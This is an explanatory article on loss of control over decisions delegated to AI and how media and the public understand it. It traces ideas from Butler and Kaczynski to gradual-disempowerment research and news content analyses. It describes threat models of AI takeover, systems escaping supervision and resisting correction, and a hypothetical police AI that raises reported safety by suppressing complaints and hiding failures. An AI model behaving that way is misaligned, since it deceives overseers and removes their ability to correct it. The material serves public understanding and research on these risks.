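# How the public and the media understand the risk of losing control over decisions delegated to AI

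## What it means to lose control over delegated decisions

Loss of control over delegated decisions is a concern in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Governments, companies and individuals already leave some choices to AI systems, such as which tax return to audit or which job applicant to interview. Some researchers warn that people could delegate so much that they can no longer make such decisions themselves, check them or reverse them. This could happen through a series of steps that each look reasonable to whoever takes them, even if no AI system resists human control.

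"Loss of control" also refers to the more vivid fear that an AI system will escape from its makers and act against them. Specialists distinguish the two meanings, though not always in the same way, and someone who reads the phrase in a headline or a poll may think of either.

### A benefits office

In a hypothetical disability benefit office, forty caseworkers read medical letters, telephone claimants and decide who qualifies. The office then buys software that reads each file and recommends payment or refusal. At first the caseworkers treat the recommendation as one more document in the file and make up their own minds. If they stopped using the software, they would only work somewhat more slowly.

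Within a year or two, most caseworkers accept the AI system's recommendation most of the time, because it is usually right, departing from it requires a written justification, and the queue is long. The office has then delegated the decision, although no rule has changed and a person still signs every letter. A delegated decision is a choice that a person or institution leaves to an AI system, either wholly or by routinely accepting its advice. The signature alone does little to protect claimants. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, cites AI-assisted targeting in war, where officers approved a system's output in as little as twenty seconds without examining how it classified people. This kind of oversight fails even with a human in place, because the reviewer has no time, cannot see the underlying data, or works for people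 who reward speed.

Managers in the benefits office then notice that caseworkers overturn three in every hundred recommendations, and they cut the staff from forty to twelve. Older colleagues retire, and nobody trains the newcomers to assess a claim from the medical letters because nobody works that way any more. Parliament amends the rules several times, and the supplier writes each amendment straight into the software. Eventually no one in the office can decide a case without the system. Dependence means that people can no longer do without the system because they have lost the skill, staff or time to decide for themselves.

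People lose control over delegated decisions when they can no longer correct, overrule or withdraw them. Dependence is uncomfortable, but it is not the same as losing control. Hospitals depend on electricity, and nobody says that they have lost control of their wards. The remaining twelve still have some control because they can ask the supplier to change a rule, and the supplier can do it. But suppose an auditor finds that the software wrongly refuses people with a particular illness, and the supplier cannot work out why. The director has the legal right to switch it off, but she leaves it on because nine thousand claims a month would otherwise go undecided and people would miss their rent.

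*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, describes the director's position in general terms, as that of an organisation that keeps its authority and its physical access to the system but has no workable alternative to it. The paper's test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of whether they have the formal right to do so. It treats the outcome as avoidable and lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions as ways to make stopping easier. An office that kept six caseworkers deciding a sample of claims without the software would probably pass the test, but somebody would have to justify the expense in every budget round.

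*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject seldom define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and in the benefits office no part of that loop still works. The staff cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one, cannot work out the correct answer, and cannot act on it without stopping payments to everyone else. The definition also allows for degrees of control, so the office may have lost control of individual claims while parliament still sets the rate of benefit. On this view, people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as in the benefits office, where the software is not trying to take over the benefits system and nobody is directing it.

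### From one office to a whole society

A country could live with one such office. The specialists' worry is about thousands of them at once, in ministries, banks, hospitals and armies.

In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a handbook chapter on AI governance, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) base the worry about losing control on two assumptions. The first is that AI systems will become capable enough that people can, and want to, automate most of the tasks in the economy, from managing infrastructure to running corporations. The second is that, despite their best efforts, people will not understand these systems well enough to be sure they do what their operators want. Whittlestone and Clarke think the second assumption is perhaps more plausible, because developers use trial and error to find a model that does well on some objective, without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour.

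Their example is a police force that deploys AI to make a community safer and later finds that the system has raised the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. The benefits office could fail in the same way. A fall in appeals might mean that decisions have improved or that claimants have given up, and a manager who watches only the number of appeals cannot tell which. Such failures become more serious than ordinary management failures if people discover them only after AI has become integral to the running of society, because correcting them may then be very hard or impossible. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine that humans might not quite realise they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on the systems.

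The obvious safeguard is to let AI advise but leave the final decision to a person. Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that this arrangement would always hold, because companies will face commercial pressure to deploy more autonomous systems, and it is unclear how people could oversee decisions that are made too fast or that they can't understand.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hypothesis that human influence over the economy, culture and the state erodes step by step as AI replaces human participation, with no sudden seizure of power. It argues that institutions treat people tolerably because they need them. Employers need labour, so they pay wages, and firms then compete for workers' spending. Governments tax those wages, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments also need officials and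 soldiers to carry out their orders, and officials have discretion. A caseworker can accept a letter that arrived a day late, and forty caseworkers who refuse to apply a cruel rule can make it unworkable. If AI systems do the work, earn the revenue and administer the rules, elections and consumer choice may survive, but without much of what gave them force. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" soon reached the technology press, in reports such as The Decoder's *Study warns*.

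Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. The governments of these states live on oil or other resources instead of taxes, so they have less reason to answer to their citizens. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, though it built its democratic institutions before it found the oil, which may explain why they lasted. To explain why governments would automate so much, Kulveit and colleagues point to competition, arguing that a state that keeps a slow and expensive human administration falls behind one that does not.

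In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to model the part of the process in which an institution loses the ability to make decisions. Managers come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, the institution gets worse at exercising judgement, until rebuilding the skill would cost more than any rational manager would spend. In the simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers deserve little weight because they come from a model in a short workshop paper, not from the records of a real agency. The mechanism is easy to recognise in the benefits office, where a few people retired and nobody ran a training course.

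### Gradual loss and sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power quickly and against human resistance. The remedies are mostly technical: testing the model for dangerous behaviour, containing it and keeping the means to shut it down. These would have done little for the director of the benefits office, who would have needed enough staff, training and a better contract with the supplier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even making every individual system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough, because faithful systems displace human participation as effectively as unfaithful ones.

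Whittlestone and Clarke observe that the best-known warnings concern a single misaligned system whose intelligence grows rapidly, but suggest that a gradual loss of control may be more plausible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how the two can combine, with threats and vulnerabilities accumulating slowly until some trigger causes an abrupt loss of control.

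Specialists differ in how they distinguish people giving up control from AI systems escaping it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls loss of control "passive" when people stop exercising meaningful oversight and "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside human control, and deals separately with human autonomy and with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. A benefits office whose staff stopped checking an AI's decisions would therefore count as a loss of control in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes the passive form in its definitions, attributing it to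 competitive pressure and strong trust in AI, but concentrates on systems that seek power because it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the term to companies' and armies' dependence on automation, an individual's deliberate release of a powerful system, and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards.

A careful reporter could read all of these and still not know which meaning to use, so a survey finding about "losing control of AI" may not be a finding about delegation.

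### Would people let it happen?

Most people new to the gradual account immediately object that the public would notice the loss of control and stop it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has developed this objection the furthest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) grants that gradual scenarios improve on older ones by including the economy, politics and culture, but says they leave out the social mechanisms by which these change. In the scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, while the public looks on and nothing counteracts the trend.

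He argues that history gives little support for such passivity. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules. The workers whom AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also draws on reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom are motivated to restore it. He thinks a single worldwide outcome is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. In the benefits office, the dismissed caseworkers could resist through their union, and the claimants through lawyers, members of parliament and a local newspaper.

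Kulveit and colleagues, writing more than a year and a half before Jedlička, argue that noticing the loss of control may not be enough to stop it, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which weakens people's means of resisting. The argument also bears on Jedlička's examples. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, but gradual disempowerment assumes that employers no longer need them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sketches a scenario with a less sinister explanation, in which people do not revolt because automation at first improves their lives, and a country that holds back loses markets to others.

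Jedlička's text is consistent with this reply. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he allows that events could follow the gradual course for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of scenarios, not as a prediction. His objection seriously weakens the case for a smooth and uniform slide, but it does not establish that resistance would come early enough to work. The reply is also incomplete, because it is strongest once AI has replaced most human work. Until then, workers, taxpayers and officials keep a good deal of leverage, and much depends on whether they recognise slow dependence as a problem while they still have that leverage.

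### How researchers study public understanding

Whether people recognise a loss of control depends partly on how they hear about it. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. One journalist might present the benefits office as a story about efficiency, in which software cleared a backlog. Another might write about unfairness to disabled claimants and call for an audit. A third might report that nobody in the office can decide a claim any more, and ask who let the staff go. All three reports could be accurate. Jedlička similarly argues that whether AI caused redundancies matters less than whom or what the public holds responsible for them.

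Content analysis is the systematic coding and counting of themes in a set of texts. Researchers sample articles, write rules for recognising each theme, and have people or software apply them, usually checking whether independent coders agree. The results show which themes appeared in the articles and how the mix changed over time, but not what readers took in. They also depend on the categories the researchers chose. A single code for "loss of control", for example, would group articles about a benefits office delegating decisions with articles about a runaway machine.

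Surveys ask people directly, and their results depend heavily on the form of the question. A prompted question names the concern and offers fixed answers, so someone who has never thought about dependence on AI can still tick "very concerned", and may mean it. An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, which researchers later sort into categories. This captures what comes to mind first but misses worries that people hold and don't mention. A concern can therefore score high in one survey and barely appear in another, and both results can be accurate. Surveys repeated before and after an event can show that opinion changed, but other things that happened in the same weeks may also have contributed.

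Researchers test whether a text changes minds by running a framing experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their views. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. But the setting is artificial, because participants read one version once, see no opposing argument, and often answer a few minutes later. A clear effect may fade within days, and those participants might never have come across the same article at home.

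## How the idea travelled from specialists to general audiences

The fear that people will drift into dependence on machines is older than the computer. General readers met versions of it in a newspaper, a short story and a magazine, and AI safety specialists have sometimes taken it from popular writing. In some of these texts people lose the ability to decide for themselves, while in others machines multiply or act too fast for anyone to stop them.

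### Early versions, 1863 to 1977

On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English settler in his twenties who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, he had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony. Butler applied Darwin's reasoning to machinery, arguing that the lever had developed into the engines of a great steamship far faster than any animal had changed. He thought usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things, and concluded that people were creating their own successors.

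In Butler's letter, people lose their supremacy by serving machines, not by asking them to make decisions. More and more people spend their lives tending and improving engines. Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs, because they will still need people to feed and repair them. He ends by calling for a war to destroy every machine. If anyone objects that society could no longer do this, he answers that the objection proves his case, because people have then created something they cannot get rid of.

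Butler's tone is satirical, but the last step of his argument resembles the test of whether people could reverse a delegation in practice. His version of the test is too broad, because it treats dependence on machines as a loss of control. The Victorians could not have given up steam, but they still decided where the trains went.

The letter is still known, partly through later books. Butler reworked it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in 1935 the Press described it as the first sketch of that book. George Dyson borrowed its title for a history of machine intelligence in the 1990s. The blogger behind Rough Type, a technology blog, had known the letter for years mainly through quotations in Dyson's book. He posted the full text in response to new predictions that people would become servants of AI, but dated it two years too late.

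In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine, since each technician knows only his own part. When faults appear, people complain to a committee and eventually get used to the faults. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, and the Machine stops. It was never hostile, but the people inside it die because they no longer know how to live without it.

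In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a different problem in the journal *Science*. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who wrote them. Wiener argued that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that its operators understand what it is doing only after the damage is done, so they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The people in his essay still have their skills but lack the time to use them, which brings him closer to the later literature on misaligned systems than to Forster.

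Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote most directly about decisions. In the 1960s he had built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers tasks that call for wisdom, such as a judge's, even if the computer could produce acceptable answers. This moral objection would apply even if people could easily take the task back. But he also thought that institutions had become dependent on computers. In his view, post-war institutions could have managed without them until they rebuilt themselves around them. By then, many people had worked on the institutions' largest programs over many years, and no single person understood them. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of technology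 out of control as a theme in political thought, included a section on "technological drift".

### A passage that changed hands

The best-documented case of the argument passing from one audience to another began with Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. He killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a scholarly paper about him. The Federal Bureau of Investigation called the unknown bomber the "Unabomber". In 1995 Kaczynski sent two newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and threatened to intensify the killings unless they published it. The Washington Post (1995) printed it on 19 September.

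Late in the manifesto, Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. In the first of two cases he considers, the machines make their own decisions without human oversight. He argues that people might "drift into a position of such dependence" that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He accepts the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over all power deliberately, and he does not expect machines to seize it.

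The drift begins as society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent. People let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are then in effective control. People could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

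Kaczynski's account resembles the story of the benefits office, but in his version nothing needs to go wrong with the machines. The office's director discovered a fault that she could not afford to fix, whereas the people in Kaczynski's account keep delegating because the machines make better decisions. This makes his argument harder to dismiss as a complaint about bad software. However, a decision can be better for a ministry and worse for a claimant, and Kaczynski does not say who judges the results. He also describes society as one large system with a single off switch, which does not allow for an office that keeps a few people in practice at making the decisions themselves.

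In the second case, a tiny human elite keeps control of the machines. It no longer needs anyone else's labour, so the rest of humanity becomes superfluous. The elite might exterminate the rest, use propaganda to reduce the birth rate, or look after people as a shepherd looks after a flock, with hobbies to keep them busy. Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument about institutions that no longer need people.

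Kaczynski also imagines that AI research fails, so machines take over only the simpler tasks and workers need ever more training to stay useful. He finds none of these futures bearable and concludes that it would be better to abandon the entire industrial system and accept the consequences. The following pages discuss how to bring about a revolution against technology. The passage on drift is therefore one step in an argument for destroying industrial society, and the people who later quoted it left out most of that argument.

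### What Kurzweil made of it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to overtake human intelligence and looked forward to it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) reprinted both of Kaczynski's cases under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", a reference to the English weavers who broke textile machines. He gave Kaczynski's name only at the end. The extract stops before Kaczynski discusses a future in which researchers fail to develop AI, and well before he calls for abandoning industry.

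Earlier in the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that if every computer had stopped in 1960, a few thousand scientists would have waited for their printouts, whereas in 1999 electricity, transport, telephones and banking would have failed. He thought the many people who took comfort in always being able to pull the plug had it backwards, because they now depended on the computers.

His reply to Kaczynski mostly concerns work and wealth. American employment, he writes, grew from 12 million jobs in 1870 to 126 million in 1998, and from a third of the civilian population to two thirds. He argues that machines destroy low-skilled jobs and create high-skilled ones, so education has kept people employed. Once the new jobs require more skill than any human can learn, he expects that people will have to merge with their technology to keep up. He argues against returning to nature because there is too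 little nature left and there are too many people.

The employment figures do not address the passage's concern, because a country can have full employment and still be unable to check what its machines decide. The proposal to merge with machines does address it. If people enhance their minds enough to follow the machines' reasoning, the decisions are no longer beyond them, but whether humans are still in control then depends on what counts as human. Kurzweil was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with, and he acknowledges that he cannot easily demonstrate his belief that the gains are worth the risk.

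The chapter closes with a dialogue between Kurzweil and an imaginary reader. She asks whether people have already reached the situation Kaczynski predicted, given what would happen if the computers stopped. Kurzweil answers that people are already that dependent on computers, but that the machines are not yet intelligent enough. People in 1999 still told computers what to do.

She is also uneasy about the source, saying that quoting a murderer discredits everyone else who worries about technology. Kurzweil concedes that the objection is legitimate, then suggests that people react to terrorism in two ways at once. They conclude that the ideas must be evil because the acts were. They also think that someone who goes to such lengths must feel strongly, and that a milder version of his view may deserve a hearing. Kurzweil offers no evidence for this, but both reactions appeared later.

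### What Joy made of it

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written software that programmers used every day. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference and came away with a partial preprint of the book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the technology magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) reported that the passage on drift troubled him more than anything else in the book. He quoted it at length, from Kurzweil's book rather than from the manifesto, and his quotation repeats small changes that Kurzweil had made. For instance, the newspaper text has people unable to turn "the machine" off, while both Kurzweil and Joy have "the machines".

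One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this single passage, and he wrote that calling its author a Luddite was not enough to dismiss the argument.

Joy then handed his friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the quotation, and watched their faces when they found out who had written it. He does not report what they thought before or after, so we learn little about their views. But he evidently expected people to take the argument more seriously without knowing who wrote it.

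One friend, Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company, answered that the changes involved in merging with robots would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant to reassure, but a reader of Forster could take his answer as a description of the danger.

Joy moved on from the subject of dependence. He read the passage as an example of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which had produced resistant bacteria. Most of the essay is about three technologies: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He argued that the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a tiny robot could multiply until it destroyed much of the living world. Small groups could cause such a disaster with knowledge alone, without a large laboratory.

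By the middle of the essay, Joy had moved from the danger he took from Kaczynski to a faster one, and his remedy fits the second. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement among societies not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Inspectors would check laboratories, and scientists would swear an oath and report violations. Inspectors can look for a forbidden organism, but it is much harder to see what they would look for in a ministry where staff have forgotten how to decide a claim and nobody has done anything forbidden.

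### What the passage's origin did to its reception

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (17 March 2000) recommended Joy's essay but complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on its quotation from the Unabomber. The technology-news report said Joy's real thesis lay elsewhere and went on to discuss self-replicating technologies. This is only one journalist's remark, but it suggests that people who wanted to embarrass Joy cared about the quoted argument about dependence because of who wrote it, while people who wanted to defend him treated it as a distraction.

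Later accounts of the essay that year also led with self-replication and extinction. In October, Dixon (2000) introduced it in *Manifest Technology*, a report for a local newspaper in New Jersey, as a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. The headline was a question about whether the future would look like *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. That month Kurzweil (2000) published *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal of Joy's call to give up research on self-replicating technologies. He argued that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy and Kurzweil had started from a passage about decisions, but within two years they were publicly debating nanobots.

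The association with a murderer damaged the argument, but it also lent Kaczynski some respectability. A collection of his writings, *Technological Slavery*, reproduces Joy's sentence about showing the passage to friends. The sentence appears before the table of contents, where publishers usually print praise, so Joy's account of an uncomfortable experiment reads something like an endorsement.

Years later, the passage reached AI safety specialists through a quiz on LessWrong, a web forum where many of them write. *Quote quiz* replaced "machines" with "AI" and asked readers to guess who had written the passage. With that change, it could pass for recent writing on gradual disempowerment. *Quote quiz answer*, from the blog The Roots of Progress, then named Kaczynski. The blogger said that he did not want to discredit the idea by association, and that ideas should be judged on their merits.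 He was interested that someone had reached this view in the 1990s, before modern neural networks, and that others had reached a version of it before computers.

That history can count for or against the argument. People who reason from general facts about complexity and convenience may have foreseen the danger early. But the argument seemed as persuasive in the age of steam as in the age of chatbots, so its appeal cannot owe much to evidence about any particular machine, and is poor evidence that the danger has come closer.

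The Roots of Progress also endorsed a rebuttal by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had discussed the manifesto in 2009. Kelly observed that people all over the world leave shacks much like Kaczynski's for cities, because technology gives them more choices than it takes away. This is a strong reply to the claim that technology destroys freedom. It is weaker against the passage on drift, which already assumes that people adopt machines willingly and for good reasons. A society can become less able to reverse these choices even if each one gives a person more options.

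Kurzweil, Joy and the quiz all withheld Kaczynski's name until readers had formed a view, plainly because the name was expected to make his argument less persuasive. They had different purposes and audiences, and none of them compared readers who knew the source with readers who did not, so the evidence for how much the name affects readers is only anecdotal.

### The modern route

Specialists began writing about the slow scenario for one another in the late 2010s. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, posted the essay "What failure looks like" in March 2019. Its first half describes a world in which machine learning makes people very good at pursuing whatever they can measure, a problem that Whittlestone and Clarke later illustrated with the example of a police force. Institutions score well on their own measures but drift away from what people care about, and human reasoning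 loses its power to correct them. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and then fail together, in a breakdown that people cannot recover from. Anyone retelling the essay could therefore choose a slow ending or an abrupt one.

By 2025 academics had put forward several versions of the idea. Jedlička, whose main objection to these versions concerns public resistance, reviews a small group of papers on it. Krook expects a slow, irrevocable decline of human autonomy, with AI systems eventually orchestrating society. Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations that build up until society collapses, and compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which institutions need not collapse. Someone who reads in a newspaper that AI risk may be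 "gradual" could reasonably imagine any of these outcomes.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, brought the argument to general readers in an essay for *The Guardian* in May 2025. He wrote that AI companies have staff who study how a rogue system might escape supervision, but that people could lose control of civilisation in a more mundane way, by becoming obsolete, which would need no hidden plot. Duvenaud preserves what is distinctive about the slow scenario by starting with the fear he does not mean. Retellings often drop that kind of statement first, as the reports on Joy did.

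Two works presented the sudden scenario to general audiences in the same year. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario with named companies and a rivalry between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, almost everyone dies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states its thesis in its title. Both works have a date or a threshold, an opponent, and an event that could be filmed, which the slow scenario mostly lacks. A film about the benefits office, for example, would have to show the change through people retiring. Forster solved this problem by ending a slow decline with a sudden stop, and Christiano's essay has a similar structure.

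A gradual loss of control can be at least as easy to explain as a sudden takeover. Most people have followed a navigation app down a road they doubted, but few have encountered an AI system trying to escape. Duvenaud could start with work and daily life, while a writer describing a sudden takeover has to move beyond them fairly quickly.

### Who carries the message, and who pays

The people who carried the argument to the public have often been insiders. Wiener, Weizenbaum, Joy and Duvenaud all worked on the technologies they warned about, and The Register listed the software and processors Joy had designed before describing his fears. Expertise makes a warning newsworthy, but whether it helps with this subject is less clear. Someone can know how to build an operating system or a neural network without knowing how a ministry loses its skills. Caseworkers, auditors and trade unionists know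 more about that, but they wrote few of the warnings in this history.

AI experts also disagree in public. Jedlička lists the researchers Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as examples of prominent experts whose outlooks range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, and argues that their views spread through the media and shape wider opinion. Readers who cannot assess the arguments have to choose between well-known experts. They may remember that experts are worried, or that they disagree, without learning what any of them thinks will happen to decisions delegated to AI.

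The funding has also changed. *The Press*, *Wired* and Kurzweil's publisher were businesses that printed texts they thought people would read. Today donor-funded non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, also produce or sponsor videos and articles about AI risk. Donors can keep funding material on an unpopular subject long after a magazine would have dropped it, so a large number of videos may reflect a few funders' priorities rather than public demand or spontaneous concern. The source of the money does not show that a claim is false, any more than Kaczynski's authorship does.

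### What measures of spread can and cannot show

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, carried out one of the larger studies of how people talk about AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and posts on Twitter (now X) from 2018 to 2024, using software that identified recurring topics from the contexts in which words appeared. They then read the most typical texts for each topic and interviewed AI professionals about them, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest that followed ChatGPT's release.

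Researchers have identified three main debates about AI. The first is about how developers make it, whether by writing rules or by training large systems whose abilities emerge. The second is about what an AI system is, from a passive tool to something like a mind. The third is about how people should use AI, especially whether to slow its development down or speed it up. A person who worries about delegated decisions could take either side in the second debate, since even a passive tool can leave the staff of a benefits office with little control over its decisions. But people who already argue about whether AI has a mind may mistake a warning about losing control for a claim that it does.

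Anthis and colleagues also identify difficulties people have in making sense of AI, including talking about it across groups, such as with colleagues, friends and family, and deciding who is responsible for its effects on society. Responsibility is especially hard to assign in the slow scenario. A story about a rogue system has a culprit, but in a gradual loss of control, responsibility is spread over managers who used the software to save money, officials who trusted it, and a parliament that never asked how it was being used.

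The study cannot show how far the idea of gradual disempowerment has spread, because its texts end in 2024 and the paper that made the phrase known appeared in January 2025. People who post on Twitter are not representative of the public, and AI professionals are even less so. An earlier study by Gilardi and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues summarise, sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, enthusiasm for acceleration, immediate social harms, and a balanced view of risks. Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into any of these, because it could count as an immediate harm in its early stages but as an existential risk if judged by its outcome.

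Simpler measures also have gaps. A view count shows that someone started a video, and perhaps that they watched for a while, but a viewer can finish a film about AI risk and remember only the robots. Counting searches for "gradual disempowerment" leaves out people who met the idea in other words, as readers of Forster or of Duvenaud's newspaper essay may have done. Counting searches for "loss of control" includes both fears without distinguishing them. Even quotations are hard to trace. A software search for Kaczynski's sentence about drifting into dependence on "the machines" would miss the version in the quiz, which replaced "machines" with another word.

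Joy's essay drew a great deal of attention, including replies from prominent people and coverage in local newspapers. But the early reports passed on a message about self-replicating technology, and their audience mostly did not hear his argument about dependence. Counting readers would therefore overstate how far that argument spread. Before he published, Joy had raised his worries with people who knew the field. They told him that experts had already written about all this, and he asked whether it had reached people.

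The evidence does not show that the slow scenario spreads less well than the sudden one. Neither Anthis and colleagues' three debates nor Gilardi and colleagues' four narratives separate the two, so neither study shows which spreads better. The history of Kaczynski's passage offers some evidence both ways. Its purely gradual argument survived almost word for word for three decades, and readers in several communities found it striking. But its author's notoriety helped keep it in view, and soon after it reached its largest audience, attention shifted to a faster and more visible danger.

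Comparing two popular books or videos would not settle the matter either, because they differ in authors, budgets and publicity as well as scenario. A fairer test would give both stories to the same presenter, with the same length and promotion, and track how each one did. It would also have to ask viewers a week later to explain, in their own words, how people had lost control. A viewer of the slow scenario who answered that the AI had escaped would have added to its view count without understanding it.

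## What news coverage says and leaves out

Most people will never read an essay by Joy or Duvenaud and are more likely to come across the risk of losing control to AI in the news. Researchers were counting the themes of news reports about AI well before chatbots became popular. Hardly any of them set out to measure the fear of slowly becoming dependent on AI, so anyone looking for it in their figures has to search under other themes.

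### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The longest series comes from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every article that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Each paragraph went to three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked which hopes or concerns on a list it expressed.

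Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as mentioning a theme if at least one worker tagged it. They had tested stricter rules on one theme, military uses of AI. Requiring two workers to agree made every tag correct but missed about four in ten of the relevant paragraphs. Requiring only one missed none that any worker had noticed, but about one tag in five was wrong. They accepted the errors because many themes were rare. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year on average.

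By this measure, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. The newspaper's growing interest in AI after 2009 does not explain the rise, because the measure is a share of AI articles. The direction of the trend is more reliable than its size, because mentions were so few that a handful of articles could greatly change the figure for a year with little AI coverage, and because Fast and Horvitz checked the workers' accuracy only for the military theme.

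The trend also mainly reflects fear of losing control of powerful AI systems, rather than of decisions delegated to AI. The list described loss of control in those terms, and its examples were Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that outwits its maker. The list also included the hope that AI would help people make better decisions, and a worker who read about a benefits office adopting new software would probably have ticked that.

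The articles did not fit the list neatly. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the rise with a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead people to lose control over systems that carried "a growing share of society's workload", from waging war to talking to customers on the telephone. That worry is about delegation at least as much as escape. The scientists belonged to a panel that Horvitz had co-chaired, so the warning became news when specialists met to discuss it. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

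### Where over-reliance falls in the news of 27 countries

A much broader study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. It includes only national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated. The researchers downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries, about 43% of them from the United States. They had found almost four times as many, but most were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

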